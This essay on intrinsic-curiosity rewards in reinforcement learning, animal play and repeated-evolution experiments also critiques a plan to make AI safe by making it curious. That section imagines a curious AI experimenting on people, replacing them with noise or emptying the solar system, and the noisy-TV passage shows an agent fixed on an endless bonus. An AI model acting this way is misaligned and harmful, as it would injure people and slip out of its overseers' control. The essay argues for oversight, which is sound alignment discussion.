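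In both worlds, the search could only adjust ingredients supplied by the experimenters, who included the recency term because they expected systematic exploration to help. The results therefore show that selection can strongly favour a novelty bonus once one is available, but they provide little evidence about how readily evolution would invent one.

They do show that an optimiser can increase fitness by building an agent that pursues something else. The bird plans to maximise the sum of both terms, so novelty is one of its goals in the same way as food. This makes novelty closer to a terminal value than the word "drive" suggests, although the distinction may not mean much in an agent this simple. Singh and colleagues regard the difference between intrinsic and ordinary rewards as one of degree. Sex is more directly connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both are only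 predictors of it.

### Curiosity as prediction error

Counting the steps since an action was last tried works as a measure of novelty in an environment of nine squares. Video game screens rarely repeat exactly, so a designer needs a measure that treats similar scenes as similar. Singh and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with first suggesting an artificial curiosity reward, which he based on the agent's own predictions. Pathak and colleagues later applied the idea to games.

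In this method, a program first reduces the current screen $s_t$ to a short list of numbers, its features $\phi(s_t)$. A neural network uses these features and the agent's chosen action to predict the features of the next screen. The game then advances, and the program compares the prediction with what appeared. The agent's bonus is the squared error, apart from a constant that sets its scale:

$$r_t=\left\|\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\right\|^2$$

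Finally, the network trains on the same error, so it predicts better next time. Suppose the agent opens a door for the first time. The network predicts features of (0.2, 0.9), and the actual features are (0.8, 0.1). The bonus is $0.6^2+0.8^2=1$. After several visits, the prediction has improved to (0.7, 0.2) and the bonus has fallen to 0.02. By then the agent can gain more from a door it has not opened.

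The results depend heavily on the choice of features. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al., 2020) lists four options: the raw pixels, the output of a network with randomly set weights, a compressed version of the picture, and features that help identify which action the agent has just taken. The last option is meant to leave out whatever the agent cannot affect, such as clouds drifting across the background. Most of the agents scored higher as training went on, even though they received no reward from the environment. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*.

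People design games to keep curious people playing, and in many games success leads to new scenery while failure sends the player back to a familiar start. An agent that seeks new scenery will therefore tend to play them well, but this doesn't show that curiosity leads to competence in general. In a world where new scenery had no connection with success, the same agent might learn a great deal without improving its score.

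Burda and colleagues showed that a bonus for prediction error can stop an agent from exploring. They placed a television showing random channels in a maze, and the agent sometimes stopped in front of it because it could never learn to predict the next picture, so the bonus never ran out. OpenAI compares the agent to a gambler at a slot machine. Features that ignore what the agent cannot affect would not solve the problem if the agent controlled the television, as it did in one of the mazes, because pressing the button changes the picture and the agent still can't predict the result.

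An agent's own limitations can produce a similar trap. Sorg and colleagues built a world with a dark room in which the agent cannot tell two squares apart. A bonus for prediction error might well keep an agent there, because more visits would never help it tell the squares apart. One possible remedy, also associated with Schmidhuber, is to reward improvement in prediction instead of error. Static would then soon earn no reward, because the agent's predictions of it never improve. However, it is hard to measure small improvements reliably while the rest of the agent is also changing.

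OpenAI responded by giving the network something easier to predict. Its method, random network distillation, passes each screen through a network whose weights are random and never change. A second network learns to predict the first one's output, which is always the same for a given picture, even if the next picture on the television is impossible to predict. The agent's bonus is the second network's error, which is large on unfamiliar screens and falls as similar ones recur.

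OpenAI tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards in which the player must explore a long series of rooms. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison (2018), the agent was the first to exceed average human performance on the game without demonstrations or access to its underlying state. It periodically found all 24 rooms of the first level. Because the game is largely deterministic, it contains few natural equivalents of the television, and success there does not show how the method copes with a noisy world.

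Go-Explore solved the same game without a curiosity bonus. It keeps an archive of places the agent has reached, grouping similar screens together, and stores a way of getting back to each place. It repeatedly selects a place from the archive, favouring those it has seldom visited, returns the agent there and lets it try random actions. It then adds any new places to the archive. The original version returned the agent to a place by restoring a saved state of the game, which could not be done with an agent in the physical world.

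Go-Explore's archive fixes a weakness of a novelty bonus that fades with familiarity. Suppose an agent explores halfway down two passages. Both beginnings are now familiar, so no bonus draws the agent back through them to the unexplored parts beyond. Go-Explore returns the agent to where it left off. The preference for rarely visited places is built into the program that selects starting points, while the agent's exploratory moves can be entirely random. The system therefore explores without a curiosity drive inside the agent.

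Unlike the Atari agents, which started with almost no knowledge, language models start with a great deal of human writing. Since 2025, researchers have tried exploration bonuses for language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning. A model rewarded only for correct answers may settle early on a few lines of reasoning and stop trying others. One kind of bonus rewards answers that the model has rarely given to the same question, and another rewards wording to which it assigned a low probability. A bonus for improbability alone would also reward random strings, much as a novelty bonus can reward an agent for watching static. Giving the bonus only for correct answers can prevent this, but the bonus then helps less on problems the model has not yet solved.

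People add novelty bonuses to agents deliberately, so even if such a bonus succeeded, it would be evidence of good engineering and would not show that language models develop a curiosity drive without one.

### Whether training needs the drive

These results are relevant to an objection from a reader of *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, who argued that a mind still in training may need a curiosity drive even if a superintelligence could do without one. Because such drives let a system learn through free play, the reader expects powerful AI to have them by default, unless its makers go to considerable trouble to avoid them.

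The bird that got stuck after one worm was excellent at planning, but it had no accurate model to plan with and no reason to collect the experience that might have improved its behaviour. Agents face a similar problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never reaches a reward, so an agent that learns only from reward has little to learn from.

Many tasks don't have that difficulty. A chess program that plays itself learns to protect its queen without a separate reward for keeping it, because losing the queen usually loses the game and every game ends in a result. The greedy language model that learned to explore levers and frozen lakes also received its reward fairly often, and it trained on records of random play. A curiosity drive matters most where rewards are rare and nobody has already gathered useful experience. Even there, Go-Explore shows that the drive can be outside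 the agent.

The objection is also weaker as a prediction about mature minds. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, the best reward function for it rewarded only eating. People can also learn without curiosity. For example, someone who finds tax law tedious can still study it to pass an exam. A sufficiently capable AI could presumably do the same, and its designers could then remove the novelty bonus.

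It is harder to say whether removing the bonus would leave the agent without curiosity. Some bonuses, called shaping rewards, speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, and their influence disappears as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues point out that such a temporary influence would have been little use in the world with empty boxes, where the habit of opening them had to survive until food arrived. The bird's recency bonus is permanent and is meant to change what the bird does. Even if the bird later learned to keep track of empty corridors, it would still plan for novelty and lose some worms as a result.

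Sorg and colleagues did not test this, because they searched for a separate best reward at each planning depth. A direct test would be to train one agent with a bonus while its planning improved, then remove the bonus and measure how long the agent kept exploring. If it kept exploring even when this hurt its performance on the task, that would suggest that training had given it a drive to explore.

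The word "mature" adds a further complication. Looking eight steps ahead is enough to make a bird effectively unlimited on nine squares, but no real mind can look far enough ahead to be unlimited in the world. Agents at any level of intelligence might therefore still benefit from some extra rewards. Sorg and colleagues argue that which rewards help depends directly on the agent's particular limits. An agent that forgets where it has looked benefits from a reward for visiting neglected places, and an agent with different limits might benefit from a different reward.

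This supports a modest version of the universalist view. Optimisers often have reason to give limited learners extra goals, and in many settings novelty will be among them. Human curiosity contains much that is missing from the bird's bonus, which fits in a single line of algebra. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, describe people looking forward to the enjoyment of finding out, feeling fond of their own curiosity and warming to a raccoon when they recognise curiosity in it.

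### Musk's claim that a curious AI would keep humanity

Elon Musk has proposed making AI safe by making it curious. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes his explanation from that July, when his company xAI was new. He thought a maximally curious AI that tried to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity", because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He likewise considered Earth more interesting than Mars. He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use, and he worried that a programmed morality could flip into its opposite.

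The post's first objection is that an AI could find humans interesting and still harm them. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their experiments usually harm the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might also decide that dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest was a more efficient way to study them. Soares similarly writes in a footnote to his post that keeping humans around is not the most effective way to satisfy a curiosity drive.

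The kinds of curiosity that researchers have built also tend to run out. A prediction-error bonus falls as its object becomes familiar, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that after enough study of human flourishing an AI would want to learn something else. Musk might answer that humanity, unlike a video game level, keeps producing new things. That is a fair point, but it only gives the AI a reason to want people who surprise it, whether or not they are happy or free. Random noise also keeps producing new things and takes far fewer resources. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that replaces people with noise and calls the scenario exaggerated, but the agent that watched the television made a similar choice on a small scale.

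Making an AI "maximally" curious raises a further problem. In the world with the boxes, the agents that opened them most often did not eat enough to have the highest fitness. The best reward balanced opening boxes against eating, which a reward for curiosity alone does not do. Astral Codex Ten accepts that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI but objects to making it the whole plan, and acknowledges that Musk's remarks may describe only part of a larger one. Adding a separate concern for people would answer much of the criticism, but that concern, rather than curiosity, would then be protecting them, and someone would again have to decide what it should include.

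A final problem is how to give an AI the kind of curiosity its trainers intend. Suppose they reward it whenever it acts curious, and it goes on to uncover lost Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons. Its goal might be to understand the universe, or to know the position of every atom in the solar system. An AI with the second goal would pass the same tests, but would later have a reason to empty the solar system, because an empty one would have no atoms to keep track of.

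Astral Codex Ten argues for starting instead with an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be maximally curious, and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. An AI whose own goal was maximal curiosity would not have that reason to stop.

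## Curiosity and play in unrelated animals

Engineers gave their Atari agents a bonus for novelty. If distantly related animals explore and play when it brings them nothing, natural selection has probably produced something like that bonus more than once, without anyone designing it. The strength of this evidence depends on what the animals' last common ancestor could already do.

Apes and birds are fairly close relatives. Their lines separated a little over 300 million years ago, and their last common ancestor was probably a small lizard-like animal that could already learn where to find food. Octopuses are much more distant, and Literary Hub's *“She’s Bouncing the Ball!” On the Uncanny Way Octopuses Play* dates the split between their line and ours to 670 million years ago. Bees are on the octopuses' side of that split and are equally distant from us. The ancestor at the split was probably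 something like a small worm, and it may have managed very simple learning, such as learning to ignore a harmless touch. Kuba, Byrne and colleagues (2006), in *When do octopuses play?*, consider it highly unlikely that octopuses and vertebrates both inherited play from this ancestor, which may not have had the mental capacity for it.

It is less clear that play evolved separately in apes and crows. *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides* (Jarmoluk and Pelled, 2025) cites evidence that fish and reptiles also play, so apes and crows may have inherited some of the tendency from a common ancestor.

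### Octopuses with pill bottles and Lego

Roland Anderson, a marine biologist at the Seattle Aquarium, had heard from colleagues that octopuses seemed to like floating thermometers. He and the animal behaviourist Jennifer Mather later tested octopuses with a pill bottle, according to Discover. Mather reports in *To boldly go where no mollusc has gone before* that some octopuses start to play with such objects instead of losing interest when they find that they aren't food. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes the earliest play on record, in which an octopus used its water jet to move a floating object around the aquarium.

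Kuba and colleagues gave 14 common octopuses two Lego objects and two kinds of food on seven consecutive days. Nine showed play-like behaviour with the Lego, mostly on days three to six, after exploring it and getting used to it. If they had handled the Lego only to find out what it was, they would probably have done so mostly at the start. *When do octopuses play?* also reports that hunger, age and sex made no significant difference, though an experiment with seven adults and seven subadults could easily miss a moderate effect.

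Jarmoluk and Pelled kept nine wild-caught octopuses of another species. Three learned to unscrew the cap of a test tube to reach a shrimp. After eating the shrimp, they played with the cap, letting it float off in the current and grabbing it back more than five times in a row. The other six never had a loose cap, so the experiment doesn't show how common play is in the species. Jarmoluk and Pelled saw the three animals play on eight occasions and call their findings preliminary. Few researchers have studied the subject. *Learning from play in octopus* reported only four known papers on exploration and play in octopuses, covering two species.

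### Bumblebees rolling balls

Bumblebees have much smaller brains than octopuses, but the evidence that they play is better because the experiments rule out more alternative explanations. Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022), in *Do bumble bees play?*, applied five criteria that Gordon Burghardt published in 2005. Under these criteria, play has no immediate use, the animal does it voluntarily or for its own sake, and the movements differ from those of useful behaviour. The animal also repeats it without falling into a fixed routine and starts it when free of stress.

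A clear path connected a bee nest to a feeding area. On one side of the path were nine wooden balls that could roll, and on the other were nine that were stuck to the floor. Over 18 days, 45 bees from one colony left the path and rolled balls 910 times. One bee rolled balls 117 times. Before their first roll, the bees entered the two areas about equally often. Afterwards, they entered the area with loose balls 1,467 times and the other area 952 times.

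The bees were probably not looking for food, since they had as much nectar and pollen as they wanted and never bit a ball or extended their mouthparts towards one. They weren't clearing the way either, since they rolled balls in all directions, including towards the path. The males tried to mate 16 times, always with female bees and never during their 330 ball rolls.

Bees rolled balls most when they were three to seven days old. To test whether this was because the balls were still new to them, the researchers introduced balls to bees of different ages. Bees up to three days old at the start averaged 11 rolls each, and those over ten days old averaged four.

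In the last experiment, 42 bees walked to their food through a chamber that was sometimes blue and sometimes yellow. Half the bees found balls only in the blue chamber, and the other half only in the yellow one. After two days, each bee chose between the two chambers, both now empty. The bees tended to choose the colour they associated with balls, although they also generally preferred yellow. The balls had therefore worked as a reward, much as food would.

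### Crows, parrots and the fear of new things

Experiments with birds usually measure neophobia, the fear of new things. Researchers time how long a bird takes to touch familiar food with a strange object beside it, then subtract the time it takes when the food is alone. Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,439 birds of 136 species in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*. Individual birds were fairly consistent from one test to the next, and species differed in how neophobic they were.

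Species with broader diets were less afraid. The delay was about a minute shorter for each additional type of food a species eats. Migratory species waited about two and a quarter minutes longer than species that stay put, though the true difference could be anywhere from a few seconds to more than four minutes. Miller and colleagues suggest that fear keeps specialists to their usual foods. Migrants pass through many places without getting to know them, so an unfamiliar object is more likely to be a danger they can't recognise.

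*Development of cognition in corvids* reports that, among crows and their relatives, species that live in towns, in family groups or in large flocks are less afraid of new objects. The effect of age varies between species. Young ravens and carrion crows become more fearful as they approach adulthood, but in the ʻalalā, the Hawaiian crow, juveniles are more fearful than adults.

A bird that quickly eats beside a strange object may be interested in the object or may be ignoring it. Experiments with parrots come closer to measuring curiosity. In *Exploration of environmental changes relates to lifestyle*, Mettke-Hofmann, Wink and colleagues (2005) put new objects into the familiar surroundings of ten parrot species to test whether species that live in one place investigate sooner and more thoroughly than nomadic species, which follow unpredictable food supplies. In *Residency and a Broad Feeding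 Spectrum are Related to Extensive Spatial Exploration*, Mettke-Hofmann, Wink and colleagues (2012) describe earlier work as showing that resident species do pay more attention to such changes. They also found that residents and species with broad diets explored space more extensively.

The parrots' situation resembles the choice between a sure lever and an unknown one. A resident parrot can use what it learns about a tree for years, like an agent with many pulls left, whereas a nomad soon leaves the tree behind. A new object is more likely to be food for a bird that eats many things, so such a bird should be more willing to test it. This is an interpretation, since nobody measured what the parrots gained by exploring.

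Diet does not relate to fear of novelty in the same way in every group of animals. Forss et al. (2019) point out in *Differences in novel food response between Pongo* that great apes other than gorillas eat very varied diets but are still rather neophobic, especially in the wild.

### Orangutans in forests and zoos

For *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans* (2015), Forss, Schuppli and colleagues placed new objects on platforms in the forest canopy and offered some of the same objects to orangutans in two zoos. The zoo orangutans approached at once, while the wild ones came gradually closer as the objects became familiar but avoided touching them over several months. The Max Planck Society's *Curious kids* describes a similar attempt, in which wild orangutans made huge circles through the forest to avoid a red flag, plastic fruit and a stuffed toy.

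Danger is an obvious explanation for why wild animals explore less than zoo animals. An unfamiliar object in a forest may be poisonous or cause an injury, and an animal absorbed in examining it may not notice a predator. Zoos remove most of these risks and provide food, so the animals have more time and energy to explore. In *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects*, Laumer, Kansal and colleagues (2025) recorded about 12,000 occasions on which orangutans examined objects in their usual surroundings. The zoo orangutans explored more often, and less fear of novelty can't explain this, because the objects were familiar. They also used 123 different exploratory actions, compared with 63 among wild orangutans.

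Orangutans seem to explore more when they have spare time. Wild orangutans almost stopped exploring objects at around eight years old, when their mothers wean them and they have to find all their own food. Zoo orangutans showed no such drop. A typical bout of exploration lasted 30 seconds in both settings, so zoo life seems to make orangutans explore more often, but not for longer at a time.

Schuppli, Nellissen and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans’ curiosity*, found a more complicated effect of food. They hung a log filled with honey near 23 wild orangutans in 170 trials. The animals looked at it in 68% of trials but touched it in only 8%, using a tool in nearly half of those. When the forest had more fruit, they looked for longer but took longer to approach. Orangutans with plenty of food may have more time to look but less reason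 to approach. Fruit was never scarce during the study, so the results don't show how orangutans would behave when truly hungry.

Zoo life changes apes' company as well as their safety and spare time. Forss and colleagues suggest that apes judge new things by watching others, and that human keepers become additional role models. In the honey experiment, orangutans came closer when a companion also approached. Comparing zoo and forest apes therefore cannot isolate the effect of a single condition, but it shows that the same kind of animal can seem very curious or hardly curious at all, depending on how it lives.

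### A drive, or only the behaviour?

An animal that keeps away from a new object may still want to investigate it. Young orangutans looked at the honey log for nearly four minutes on average, compared with 34 seconds for the adult males. They also approached it sooner, but they scratched and made alarmed sounds in more trials than the males did. Attraction to novelty and fear of it seem to be separate, so a cautious wild orangutan may be as curious as one in a zoo but have a stronger reason to hold back.

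The bee experiments are the best evidence of a drive. The bees kept rolling balls even though it never produced food, and they preferred places where they had done it. Bees must handle flowers to get nectar, so selection may have made handling things rewarding in general. Ball rolling would then be a by-product, but it would still come from a drive, just as people enjoy puzzle games because of a drive that did not evolve for puzzles.

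Whether the bees enjoy it is much less certain. Galpayage Dona and colleagues think their results support the idea that insects have positive feelings. But the simulated bird with a novelty bonus also returned to neglected corridors because of a reward, and few people would say it enjoyed doing so. Jarmoluk and Pelled write that play appears to satisfy an octopus's intellectual and emotional needs, but counting how often an octopus grabs a cap can't show this.

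### Whether a machine would need to play

In the comment under Soares's post, Branwen argues that animals play because they can't copy a trained brain. A kitten trips over its paws when it pounces. An adult cat that hunted so badly would starve, so the kitten has to practise while its mother still feeds it. Every kitten starts from almost nothing, because its mother can't copy her trained brain into it and its genes can't hold everything she has learned. The makers of a robot cat could copy the trained weights into each new body, which would then only have to adjust to small differences in its legs and joints.

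Robot makers already do something like this. They train a network in a simulation that randomly changes friction, weights and sizes from one run to the next. Because the simulated world is never exactly the same twice, the network learns to work out during each run how its body responds, and a real robot becomes one more variation to adapt to. Branwen's examples include Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand, and DeepMind's football-playing robots, and he says such networks adapt to real bodies within seconds.

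Some of the animal evidence fits his account. Bees rolled balls most in their first week, and in females this peak came before foraging increased. But the bees did not get faster at rolling with practice, and nobody has tested whether bees that roll balls become better at handling flowers. According to New Atlas, the researchers say the evolutionary advantage needs further study.

Some animals still play as adults. If play only trained an unskilled brain, it should fade once the animal became competent. Jarmoluk and Pelled's octopuses were all adults, and some parrots play throughout their lives. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* suggests that parrots may do so to cope with varied surroundings and to practise finding many kinds of food. A parrot born with a copy of a skilled parent's brain would still need this practice, because the parent would know nothing about foods it had never met.

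Pooled experience, which Branwen's account of curiosity also relies on, would greatly reduce how much each robot had to explore. But at least one robot would still have to handle a new object, or the robots' makers would have to simulate the object.

The simulations also resemble play in several ways. Mistakes do little harm, the conditions keep changing, and nothing useful gets done at the time. But a kitten chooses what to pounce on, while engineers choose what the simulation varies and reward the network only for the task. A robot trained this way can do without a drive to play because the engineers have arranged its practice. If its surroundings later changed in ways they had not thought to simulate, it would need new practice, and a drive to play would be one way to get it.

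## Rerunning evolution in bacteria and in software

Octopuses, bees and crows all explore, but nobody can test what their common ancestors could do or rerun their evolution to see whether it would turn out the same way. Biologists can do both with bacteria and self-copying computer programs. These organisms are too simple to be curious in any interesting sense, but the experiments address the more basic question of how reliably selection produces a complicated trait that would be useful.

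### Gould, Conway Morris and the tape of life

Gould doubted that a replay of life's tape would produce humans again, partly because of mass extinctions. Orgogozo explains that many animal body plans existed in the Cambrian period, over 480 million years ago, but only a few survived. Gould saw nothing obviously superior about the survivors, so he compared mass extinctions to lotteries. If *Pikaia*, a small early relative of the vertebrates, had died out, unfamiliar animals might have taken the place of fish, birds and people.

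Conway Morris replied that evolution can take many routes but that its "destinations are limited", as quoted in National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*. He compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity eventually brings to the ocean. *Evolution*, a 2010 paper defending the predictability of evolution, finds convergence even among microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms, separately evolved a rotary motor for swimming.

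*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) compares woodpeckers with the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar. Both find grubs in dead wood and dig them out, but the woodpecker uses its beak and the aye-aye uses its fingers. Conway Morris could cite their shared way of life in support of his view, and Gould could cite their different anatomy in support of his.

Blount and colleagues also point out that Gould described replaying evolution both from an identical start and from a slightly different one, without distinguishing between the two. Biologists have since run both kinds of experiment.

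### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski, now at Michigan State University, started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestral strain. They live in identical flasks of sugary broth, and every day his team moves a small sample from each flask into fresh broth. The team also periodically freezes some cells from each population at −80°C, according to W. W. Norton's *Natural Selection in the Laboratory*. Researchers can revive the frozen bacteria to test them in competition with their descendants or to restart evolution from an earlier point.

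Much of what happened was repeatable. The LTEE website reports that fitness followed very similar, though not identical, paths in the twelve populations, and it lists cell size as another example of parallel evolution. The similarity in fitness may not be surprising, it adds, because fitness combines the effects of many underlying changes. Blount and colleagues reviewed many such experiments and also found that populations resemble each other more in overall fitness than in individual traits and genes. Populations that do equally well in the environment where they evolved also tend to differ more in a new one.

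The broth contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After 15 years, cells in one flask evolved the ability to use it, and their descendants took over most of that population. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 30 years this was still the only one of the twelve populations to have done so.

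The ability might have come from a very rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations might have made it easier to evolve. To find out, Blount, Lenski and their colleagues thawed bacteria from different stages of the population's history and let them evolve again. If the mutation was merely rare, the early bacteria should have been as likely to evolve the ability as the later ones. But The Scientist's *Evolution loves history* reports that bacteria from the first 15,000 generations never did, while some from later generations did. The ability therefore depended on mutations that had accumulated beforehand.

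These reruns are strong evidence that history mattered, but the experiment gives only a very rough estimate of how rare the ability is. One success in twelve is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 38% over the same period.

A trait that depends on history is also not necessarily rare. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that evolution was very repeatable and often depended on earlier mutations.

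### Separating adaptation, chance and history

Lenski's twelve populations had the same ancestor, so comparing them mostly shows the effects of chance. In *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution* (1995), Travisano, Mongold and colleagues ran two experiments with bacteria whose founders already differed, which let them separate the effects of adaptation, chance and history.

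The method is to start several populations from each founder, keep them all in the same environment, and measure a trait at the beginning and the end. One can write the final value for population $j$ from founder $i$ as

$$x_{ij}=\mu+h_i+c_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all the populations, $h_i$ is how far the average for founder $i$'s descendants lies from $\mu$, and $c_{ij}$ is how far one population lies from the average for its founder. Adaptation is the change in the overall average since the start. The effect of history is the spread among the $h_i$, and the effect of chance is the spread among the $c_{ij}$.

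The following numbers are invented. Each founder starts two populations.

| | Founder A | Founder B | Founder C | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness at the start | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Fitness at the end | 1.09, 1.11 | 1.10, 1.12 | 1.11, 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Cell size at the start | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Cell size at the end | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.65 |

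Average fitness rises by 0.26. Founders A and C started 0.30 apart in fitness, but their descendants' averages are only 0.02 apart, which is no more than the difference between two populations from the same founder. Adaptation has almost erased the effect of history on fitness. By contrast, average cell size rises by only 0.05, populations from the same founder differ by 0.10, and A's and C's descendants are still 0.30 apart, compared with 0.40 at the start.

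Travisano and colleagues found that their populations of bacteria reached similar fitness whatever their history and whatever chance events followed. History and chance had more influence on cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness. If the same is true of minds, which is a large extrapolation from bacteria, they should converge on finding things out wherever doing so greatly improves fitness, but the feelings that accompany it could vary with ancestry.

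The founders in such experiments are also much more similar to each other than an ape is to an octopus. Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable in close relatives, but that different outcomes become more likely as lineages diverge. Smith, Smith and colleagues found in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* that both distant ancestry and recent adaptation affected how fit bacteria became, but only the effect of recent adaptation was predictable.

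### Programs that evolve logic

In software, researchers can record every mutation and change what selection favours. In Avida, a successor to the digital world Tierra, small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues began each run with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program. Fifteen of the instructions let the program copy itself efficiently, and the other 35 did nothing. Each new program replaced its parent or one of its parent's neighbours.

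A program could run faster by performing any of nine logic operations on strings of 32 binary digits. The only logic instruction was "nand", which gives 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. Programs had to build the other operations from it. The hardest was EQU, which gives 1 wherever the two inputs match. For the inputs 1100 and 1010, nand gives 0111 and EQU gives 1001. EQU needs at least five nand operations, and performing it multiplied a program's speed by 32, while the simplest operations doubled it.

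The researchers then varied which operations earned this extra speed.

| Operations that earned extra speed | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The middle row combines 36 versions of the experiment, each with a different operation or pair of operations left unrewarded. EQU evolved at least once in every version, so no particular simpler operation was essential. The difference between 46% and 34% could easily be due to chance.

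Removing all the intermediate rewards had a much larger effect. All 50 populations in the bottom row failed to evolve EQU, even though they tried more variants, about 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million when every operation earned a reward. A true success rate of up to about 6% would be compatible with this result, so EQU may still have been possible without those rewards, but it was clearly much harder to reach.

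The routes to EQU varied greatly. In principle, 16 mutations could have turned the ancestor into a program that performed it. The successful lineages took between 51 and 721 steps, where a step is a generation in which a program differed from its parent. The first programs to perform EQU used between 17 and 43 instructions to do it.

Some of those routes included a step that was harmful when it occurred. In one lineage, a mutation destroyed a simpler operation and more than halved the program's fitness, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on it. The same test showed that EQU also depended on an initially harmful mutation in two other populations.

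One objection is that the researchers made success likely by choosing an operation with useful simpler parts. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires complex features to build on useful earlier ones. This is a good answer to the claim that complex features cannot evolve, but it leaves open how often useful intermediate steps exist in nature, because the experimenters decided what to reward. To argue that curiosity is convergent, one must therefore show that partial versions of it usually help, or are by-products of something else that helps, as well as that a fully curious animal does well. Occasionally trying a second feeding place might be one such partial version, since it could help an animal that can't estimate the value of information.

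### The evolution of learning

Exploration is of little use to an organism that can't learn from it. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, used Avida to study how organisms evolve the ability to connect a signal with the right response. Michigan State University's *Evolution of learning is key to better artificial intelligence* describes organisms that had to follow a trail by using signals that showed which way to turn. When one of the successful learners took a wrong turn, it corrected itself, remembered which direction the signal meant, and followed the rest of the trail without error. Some organisms could relearn the signals when the researchers switched them partway along.

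Pontes says that the populations evolved through the same behavioural phases that earlier scientists had proposed but could not observe. Such abilities could plausibly build on each other. Correcting a wrong turn helps an organism that remembers nothing, and an organism that also remembers the signal needs to correct it only once. Relearning then becomes useful if signals change.

Learning was far from inevitable, however. Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating mutations facilitate learning*, say that it can evolve in digital organisms but rarely does. They chose it for replay experiments on potentiating mutations, which make a trait more likely to evolve later, as the early mutations did for citrate use. Pontes also says that only certain environments encouraged learning. Organisms that did learn were not necessarily curious, because they could learn from mistakes they happened to make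 without looking for information.

### What our own existence can tell us

Unlike the history of human intelligence, these experiments include the populations that failed. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must belong to a species in which it evolved, so even if that happened on only one planet in a billion, everyone asking would live on such a planet. If only curious and cooperative species ever do science, every scientist will likewise find both traits in their own ancestry, however rare the traits are elsewhere.

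Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, examine this observation selection effect because some writers had argued that engineers should be able to build human-level intelligence, given that blind evolution did. They compare two hypotheses: that intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and that it evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$ of them. Whether our existence favours the first hypothesis depends on how we should reason from the fact that we are observers, and philosophers disagree about that.

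Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, here all the people in the rooms. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Everybody is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms raises the probability of heads to 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your number. Seeing it cancels this advantage and leaves heads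 and tails equally likely.

The self-indication assumption gives a factor of about $10^{1000}$ in favour of intelligence being easy to evolve, which would outweigh almost any biological evidence against it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will find it objectionable to settle an empirical question this way. Under the self-sampling assumption, with a reference class such as all evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved is no evidence either way, so we have to look at the biology.

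The most useful evidence comes from traits that were not needed for our existence. People would still be here if octopuses and crows had never become clever, so their intelligence is evidence that complex learning can evolve fairly readily in animals with nervous systems. It isn't conclusive, because these animals may have inherited something essential from a shared ancestor. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that came from a common ancestor. The lack of a second technological species also doesn't show that such species are hard to evolve, since humans may have prevented one by occupying its niche.

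Some researchers think our existence is evidence about how easily life starts. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes Whitmire's argument that we should ask how likely life on Earth was before it arose, even though we already know that it did. By that standard, its existence favours the view that life starts easily, and the same reasoning could apply to intelligence.

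### Whether intelligence needed several improbable steps

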